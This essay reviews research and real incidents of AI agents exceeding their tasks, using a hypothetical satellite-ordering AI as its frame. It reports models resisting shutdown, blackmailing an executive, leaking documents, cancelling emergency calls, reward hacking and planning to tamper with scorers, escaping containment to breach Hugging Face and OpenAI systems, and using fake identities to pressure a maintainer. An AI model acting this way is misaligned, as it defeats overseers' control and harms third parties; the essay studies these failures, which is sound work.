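Developers set rules for what an agent should do when its task runs into trouble, and researchers have tested what agents actually do. In some tests, the agent has an ordinary job, such as handling a company's email, and comes across something that would stop it. In others, the agent plays the leader of a country in a nuclear crisis, so dealing with the threat is its job. The tests that made headlines about AI and nuclear weapons were of this second kind. The satellite AI's situation is like the first kind, because its order doesn't mention war.

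### A shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested how models react when someone is about to switch them off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls this the most comprehensive test of its kind so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

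Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and the models had no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt them. He is more interested in what happened when the instructions changed. When the user's prompt told models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt put the shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

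Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then gave three leading models clearer instructions. When they explained that the models could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said the reason for the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after hearing that, so the result fits better with models that were unsure which of two instructions took priority.

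Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He objects to stronger conclusions because the experiment involved a single harmless task, and because one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions. The last point is less reassuring for a company that uses that model, Grok 4, which kept working in two thirds of runs after a clear instruction.

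The experiment is relevant to the satellite mainly because it tests whether an AI would protect its task with the means at hand. Some models did this against a decision by the people in charge, though nobody had asked them to. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would notice a threat, because the models were told of it in a message.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiments, published in June 2025, are closer to the satellite example because the model comes across the threat while doing its work. The legal scholar Peter Salib describes them in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). The researchers tested 16 models from several developers and told each one that a company had bought it to manage email. In many runs, they also gave the model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The model could read the company's old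 messages and send new ones.

Some of those messages revealed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model that afternoon, and another revealed that he was having an affair. In a comparison of five models from five companies, each model blackmailed Kyle in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. When the researchers removed the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone.

Here the models did several of the things in the four claims. They noticed a threat among ordinary emails, connected it with their own work and acted on it. Blackmail also partly supports the last claim, since it is an attempt to control the person who makes the decision. But the researchers had put the threat and the blackmail material in the same set of emails, so the models didn't have to search for a way to pressure Kyle, whereas an AI that wanted missiles would have to find a seller.

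In a second scenario, nobody threatened to replace the model, but the company had changed direction, so its plans conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. An apparent competitor then asked for confidential documents. The researchers made it clear that the model wouldn't suffer for refusing or gain from agreeing. All 16 models leaked documents in some runs. The rates were 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6 per cent for GPT-4o, but 99 or 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models. In the control runs, Llama 4 Maverick leaked once in a hundred attempts, and no other model leaked.

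The leaks are in some ways better evidence than the blackmail for the theory behind instrumental convergence, because only the assigned goal could explain them. The blackmail is harder to interpret because in some runs the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would be a better system with the same aims. It therefore had little instrumental reason to stay, yet Salib reports high rates of misconduct in these runs too. Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that nobody could verify the claim about shared priorities. That doubt may explain the misconduct, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the models may instead have been following a familiar kind of story about a machine that fights for its life.

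In a third, more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. On average, the models cancelled it about 60 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 per cent of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

The main objection to these results is that the researchers left the models few other options. In some versions of the blackmail scenario, the old emails showed that other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib grants that without this information many models would have tried persuasion first. In the earlier calculations, the value of weapons to the satellite AI depended on its alternatives, and a spare satellite was usually the better choice. Anthropic's researchers had removed the comparable harmless options, so their blackmail rates apply only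 to cases where such options have run out.

Salib replies that situations like Kyle's are common, since companies replace their models all the time. This is a good reply about replacement, but it applies less well to threats such as war, when a satellite company could still turn to its insurers, use other launch sites or do nothing.

The models might also have realised that Kyle didn't exist. When Anthropic asked them to consider first whether they were in a test, they misbehaved less in the runs where they said they suspected one. Salib concludes that they may behave worse in real jobs than in tests. The comparison somewhat supports this, but those runs may also have differed from the others in other ways.

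### Giving instrumental goals a score

Other researchers have tried to measure the tendency directly. A benchmark called InstrumentalEval has 76 tasks in six groups, each based on one of the classic convergent drives. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies it to saved stages in the training of OLMo-3, an open language model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when a program can check that its answer is right.) Another language model reads each response and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how far it pursues an instrumental goal. The instrumental rate is then

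responses that pass a score of 0.5 ÷ all responses

The researchers also check how often two judges agree. Identical overall rates mean very little if the judges flag different responses. With invented numbers, if each judge flagged 19 of the 76 responses, both would report a rate of 25 per cent. But if they had flagged completely different responses, they would agree on only 38 of the 76, about as often as two coin tosses match.

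With 76 tasks, one response moves the rate by about 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between models may be noise. The cut-off also hides differences in degree, because a score of 0.51 counts as much as a score of 1. A more basic limit for the satellite question is that the tasks are built around the drives. A high rate would show that a model pursues survival or resources when a situation invites it to, but not how often such situations arise while ordering solar cells. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* itself treats the thesis as conditional, since ability and goal-directedness make such behaviour useful only in some circumstances.

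### An agent with a nuclear strike on its menu

The remaining tests of dangerous action begin with a crisis. *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 language models. In the war scenarios, the agent had to make its country dominant through war or resist a foreign invasion. In the laboratory scenarios, it had to win scientific recognition or fight a pandemic, and the catastrophic action was a form of human gene editing.

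In each round, the agent chose from a list of 13 actions, one of which was catastrophic. A second language model then described what happened next, and three-quarters of these updates were bad news. The researchers designed the simulation so that the agent couldn't fully achieve its task without neglecting other values, such as avoiding harm. The agent had the authority to choose any action. The instructions encouraged it to ask a superior about the catastrophic one if it was unsure, but the superior always refused.

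Most models took the catastrophic action, at rates from 13 to 99 per cent, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused in the war scenarios. Nearly three quarters of these decisions came within the first ten rounds. In up to 80 per cent of the cases that ended in catastrophe, depending on the model and scenario, the agent had asked for permission, been refused, and acted anyway.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues required GPT-4o to get permission before taking the catastrophic action. In 1,000 runs of each scenario, the agent acted without asking at most 6 times, and acted despite a refusal or an unhelpful reply at most 8 times. One sentence of instructions thus greatly reduced the danger, though the researchers rightly stress that written restrictions don't guarantee safety. A failure in one run out of 125 would be intolerable for nuclear weapons. Letting the agent abandon its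 task also helped, but it still often chose the catastrophic action.

The researchers also varied the scenario to see what affected the agent's choice, and the results partly fit the earlier rule for choosing protection. Agents chose the catastrophic action more often when the description called it more effective, as the rule predicts. Under the rule, a more valuable task can also justify measures that use more resources, but raising the importance of the task had no clear effect. Agents also chose the action less often when it would kill more people, although the rule leaves out harm to others. So GPT-4o, the model in this experiment, gave some weight to the victims, unlike a maximiser concerned only with its task, but not enough to stop it from sometimes choosing the catastrophic action.

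Most models were also more willing to act to resist an invasion than to dominate other countries. If that pattern is general, an agent may go further to prevent a loss than to make a gain, and a threat to a satellite would be the more dangerous case. However, the laboratory scenarios showed no significant difference of this kind.

### Payne's war games

The study that drew most attention was *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London. In a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns in total, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 or so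 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys cities. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

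| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row needs a correction. The game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more drastic one to simulate accidents, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. Payne reports this, but a LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes him for also saying that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to start one. The post adds that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 could not respond to the accidents.

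A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he can't attribute the whole change to the deadline. The deadline in the satellite order was meant to limit the AI's planning, but these results suggest it could also make the AI more reckless just before time runs out, if failing by then means failing for good.

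### Did the rules of the game cause the escalation?

The strongest reason to doubt Payne's headline figure is that his rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead in territory won the game. Conceding usually meant losing territory, because a concession ranked lower on the escalation scale than almost anything the opponent might do. Players could see the results of earlier turns and learn from them. Models trained to do well at tasks could be expected to keep escalating under these rules, although the rules also penalized fighting by wearing down both sides' forces.

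Payne also addresses the related criticism that the Cold War setting had primed the models. The three models behaved very differently with the same background material, he replies, and each kept its own style whichever country it led. In one game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signals. Nuclear strikes occurred in 95 per cent of the 21 games, or 20, so this must have been the one without a strike. The rules therefore didn't force the models to use nuclear weapons. But every model faced the same rewards, so comparing them can't show how much the rewards contributed to their behaviour. Testing that would require replaying the games with a different rule about territory.

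A differently designed game gave a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute into a military crisis. Over several turns, the AI players made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised League and Dawson after reading Payne. In an earlier wargame, summarised by the research institute Stanford HAI, all five models escalated to some degree. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback.

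*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and simpler test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 9,514 prompts by filling in real countries and adding sentences about the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list of options, giving about 380,000 answers. In the questions about crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

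Part of the difference from Payne's 95 per cent arises because he counted games rather than individual decisions, and each game contained about 31 decisions across both players. If every decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, then 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent, of games would include at least one. Decisions in a real crisis aren't independent, and the calculation leaves half of the gap unexplained, but it shows that a low rate per answer and a high rate per game can describe fairly similar behaviour.

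Jensen and colleagues also asked whether a country without nuclear weapons should try to get them. This is the closest question in these tests to the claim that the satellite AI would acquire weapons. Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model ERNIE advised against it every time, and even the model most open to the idea advised against it in 99 per cent of its answers. A country at risk of invasion has a much better reason to want such weapons than a satellite company does. However, the models were only giving advice, and the options, "non-proliferation" and "proliferation", made it fairly obvious which answer most people would approve of.

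The answers about crises were less consistent, with all five answers to the same prompt agreeing only 43 per cent of the time. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of cases when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic strike was possible raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the models are more or less cautious than people.

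### From a nuclear crisis to a satellite order

In all these nuclear tests, the researchers supply the war, the weapons and the authority to use them. The satellite AI starts with none of these. It would have to think of nuclear war, see weapons as a remedy, find a way to get them, and then decide to go ahead. The tests by Xu, Payne and Jensen mainly concern the last step.

The chance that an ordinary task ends in an attempt to get weapons is therefore a product of several probabilities:

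P(thinks of war) × P(considers weapons, given that) × P(chooses them, given both)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings up nuclear war in 30 per cent of its satellite plans, considers weapons as a remedy in one in a thousand of those, and then chooses them 95 per cent of the time. It would attempt to use that remedy in about 3 plans out of 10,000. If it considered weapons in one in ten of the plans that mention nuclear war, the figure would be almost 3 in 100. None of the nuclear tests measures how often a model brings up nuclear war or how often it then considers weapons, so they can't distinguish between these cases. Payne's 95 per cent isn't a good estimate of how often it would then choose weapons either, because his players already had them and commanded an army.

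Another objection is that nobody would put an AI in that position. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that American law and an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents require human control. It argues that the greater concern is AI making people more likely to start a war, through arms races, misleading information and faster weapons. Jensen and colleagues also expect people to keep the final decision, but point out that AI could shape the advice they receive. Both points are about governments, and a company's satellite AI would be even less likely to control a launch and is unlikely to advise a president.

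A closer test would combine parts of these experiments. Researchers could ask an agent to run a satellite project and include reports of a growing international crisis among the ordinary news about launch weather and suppliers. The agent would have some harmless precautions available, such as a second launch site, and a forbidden measure that would work better. Comparing these runs with others that leave out the crisis would show whether the threat changed the agent's plans, and whether the agent used the harmless precautions before it tried the forbidden measure. Anthropic's experiment with Kyle comes closest to this, but some versions left the agent no harmless option.

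### Leaving the scope of a security test

An agent can also go beyond its task when nothing threatens that task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported such a case on 28 September 2026. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model a security test in a simulated environment that also contained software outside the test's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on such software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Some of the attacks used fake identities to deceive people.

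The attacks are more relevant to the last of the four claims than the shutdown test is, because the agent went after systems it had no permission to use. They also test the kind of limit a satellite company would depend on. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets after AISI narrowed the written scope to a list of local systems.

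Before attacking, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. It got an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A rule that an agent must ask before a risky step therefore works only if somebody gives a clear answer. For example, a satellite AI that asks whether it may contact a government shouldn't be able to treat an out-of-office message as approval.

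AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the rates don't describe the product that customers use. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have recognised the simulation. In Anthropic's experiments, models seemed to behave better when they suspected a test, but suspicion could have the opposite effect in a security test, because an agent that believes its targets are fake has less reason to spare them. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents outside simulations, AISI concludes that the model could possibly attempt the same thing in the real world.

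A more recent AISI result differs from this one because breaking into a network was the agents' assigned task. In December 2026, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI gave the agents this goal but no method, and they worked out their own techniques. Because they stayed within their assignment, the result is evidence of what such agents can do, but doesn't show whether they would do it uninvited.

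The test does affect one assumption behind the satellite calculations, that forbidden means take a lot of resources. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so an agent might need very few resources to break into somebody else's systems, unlike one that wanted missiles. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond, so the test can't be used to estimate the chance that someone would catch the agent and end its project.

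## Have AI agents with narrow tasks gone beyond them in the real world?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real companies or people during a security test. The tasks were narrow. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, an agent had to break into one practice target and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Many of the agents looked for means that nobody had given them, as the satellite AI would under the last of the four claims. For the satellite example, it matters whether they did this to guard against a threat or to find a shorter way to the flag.

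### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent was told to exploit a piece of software using only one specified flaw. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

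Many of the exercises were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw gave no way into the software. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for each other in a system that supplied them with software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

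Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the exercise, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, the agents spent days looking for ways around the check they expected, such as replacing the target software with an easier version, falsifying their transcripts or tampering with the scorer.

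Some agents hoped that private data at Hugging Face would include records of earlier attempts, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. They reached private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says that none of this improved their scores.

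### A threat or a shortcut?

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system look for the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted credentials or computing infrastructure more generally. An agent could have several motives, but the main one was the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

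These figures are rough. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and no time to check the classifications in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Still, the count was 97 out of 100, so many of the classifications could be wrong without changing the overall finding.

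Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it out. The check could only expose cheating, so an agent that had solved its exercise in the permitted way would have had no reason to avoid it. The attack was therefore mainly a search for an easier way to pass.

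The check didn't exist, which is also relevant to the satellite. An AI acts on its estimate of a danger, so if it misread a report about a missile test, it might take drastic measures against a war that nobody was planning.

The agents also faced something closer to an outside threat, because their computers sometimes reset without warning and wiped recent work. The agents told each other about the resets, built automatic logs to track them and apparently saved copies of their notes on the message board. They thus noticed a threat, allowed for it and protected against it. Their precautions were much like keeping a second copy of the satellite's design files, except that they had no permission to use the board. Some agents also hoped to cause resets, because a reset might erase evidence of cheating or load an easier target.

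### Did the agents seek resources and survival?

OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. For example, the first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers had no clear explanation of how this would help with its task. It reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it had a large budget left to help others.

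This looks a lot like the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro predicted. But the group had many different tasks, so general-purpose resources were more useful to it than they would be to an AI with a single task. An AI that only had to build a satellite would have less reason to collect credentials without knowing what they were for.

The agents were much less protective of their own survival. Some of the group's experiments could crash or end the run of the agent that carried them out, but agents volunteered anyway. One agent with a large budget left believed it had ruined its chances by seeing the flag too early. It judged its utility to be "maybe already near zero" and agreed to end its run for an experiment.

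Another agent thought its flag was more than 90 per cent likely to be right. It estimated that a risky trick would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20 per cent, so it abandoned the trick. Both decisions fit the earlier rule for choosing protection and the idea that survival is only an instrumental goal, because continuing to run doesn't help an agent with a hopeless task.

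That doesn't explain why the agents helped each other so much. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. The same training may also have made the agents willing to help.

### Did they know they were outside their task?

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later read contradict a July suggestion by Fortune (2026) that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is more plausible, since the agents seem to have sought information and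 access, not damage.

Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90 per cent joined. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

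The agents also accepted permission from each other. One had stopped because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face, but it continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In AISI's later simulated test, GPT-6 Astra treated an automatic reply as approval. A company that requires its satellite AI to get approval therefore has to specify who can give it.

### Anthropic's three incidents

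After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests.

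In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In another run, an internal research model couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 other targets. It broke into one of them and stopped once it realised that it was real.

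The remaining run involved Mythos 5 and is the clearest example of an agent seeking new means. It planned to publish malicious software in a public registry, where it expected the fictional company to install it. Publishing there required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways to get money for one, all of which failed. Then it found an email provider that didn't require a number, and it stopped looking for a number or for money, which had been useful only as a step towards the flag.

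Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. The software ran on 15 real computers before the registry removed it.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an interest in that conclusion, though it also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. An agent can do harm this way without having a goal of its own. A flag was enough to make Mythos 5 look for money, and none of the three models was responding to a threat.

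### The UK institute's test

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. In 122 attempts at two security challenges, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, according to the AISI paper that Willison (2026) quotes. All 19 failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the actions occurred in 10 of the attempts, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

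*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. They created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had to approve the code. This was a small but real attempt to control a human decision to complete a narrow task. A satellite AI might similarly pressure an official who was slow to grant a launch licence.

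AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, or about 1 in 12, is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only runs that got into real systems. AISI had also given every agent internet access.

Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' powerful new products. That is less likely given that AISI, a government body with no model to sell, saw similar behaviour in models from both companies.

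### Which explanations fit?

People have mainly blamed badly configured tests, unclear instructions and training that rewards success by any means. The table compares how the agents got online and what their instructions ruled out.

| Test | How agents reached the internet | What the instructions ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke through the barriers | Every method except the specified flaw |
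| Anthropic | A connection was open by mistake | Nothing, but they said there was no internet access |
| AISI | AISI provided access | Nothing explicit about conduct online |

Anthropic's models reached real companies because of bad configuration, but OpenAI's agents had to exploit previously unknown weaknesses to get out. Unclear instructions may explain more of Anthropic's and AISI's incidents. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. Clearer instructions would help but wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI's agents had a clear limit and often acknowledged that they were breaking it.

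The evidence about training comes mostly from OpenAI. In a training run that contributed to the internal model behind most of the attack, complex cheating became more common and training then reinforced it. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the later behaviour. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, and a firm conclusion would require training a similar model without those rewards. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

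This explanation also casts doubt on the satellite example's assumption that the order becomes the AI's final goal. OpenAI's agents behaved as if they wanted a passing score and cared little about the exercise itself. A satellite AI with the same habit might want the company to record the satellite as working, which would make it more likely to fake a vibration test than to buy missiles.

OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it gives its customers, and their absence mattered. When it later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, adding its usual ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the rate more than 100-fold in some cases.

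### Agents with nothing to lose

The impossible tasks contributed more to the cheating than is usually recognised. Suppose a pass scores 1 and anything else scores 0. An honest agent with an impossible task has an expected score of 0. If cheating has a 2 per cent chance of working, it raises the expected score to 0.02, so it is the better choice even if the other 98 per cent of attempts end the agent's run. A satellite AI with a 95 per cent chance of success has much more to lose, because a 20 per cent risk of ending the project would reduce its expected score by 0.19.

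OpenAI now plans to reward models for correctly recognising that a task is impossible, asking for clarification or stopping safely. As a hypothetical example, if success scored 1, failure scored 0 and a correct report that a task is impossible scored 0.3, cheating would raise an agent's average score only if it had more than a 30 per cent chance of working. The reward has to be limited to correct reports, because if every such report scored 0.3, an agent with a 20 per cent chance of solving a difficult task would score higher on average by giving up.

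The satellite AI could also have nothing to lose if, for example, the government permanently refused its launch licence. On this evidence, a company should worry more about what its AI does after such a refusal than about how it handles a 0.8 per cent risk of nuclear war. The instruction to stop and report a problem matters most when the project is already failing.

### What do the incidents leave open?

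None of the incidents began when an event like a war threatened a task that was going well. The computer resets come closest, and the agents mostly responded by keeping records and testing theories about the cause. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents will acquire new means to get a result, but weak evidence about how far they would go to protect that result.

The agents also used means close to their ordinary work. An agent with a hacking task already has the skills and tools to break into another computer. An agent that orders solar cells would have to go much further from its work to get weapons, though it might break into a supplier's computer if it had the skills and the supplier had stopped answering its emails.

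The incidents also provide some evidence about the risk of being stopped, which the satellite calculations set at either 20 per cent or 0.01 per cent. An OpenAI team saw activity on an earlier message board in late May, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings. Anthropic did not find any of its incidents until late July, though the earliest took place in April. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. Hugging Face, however, shut its attackers out within about two days.

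An agent that breaks into a computer may therefore have time to finish a short task before anyone notices. A purchase of missiles would be harder to hide because it involves sellers, payments and shipping. A satellite project takes years, so even if a break-in stayed hidden for three months, its discovery could still end the project.
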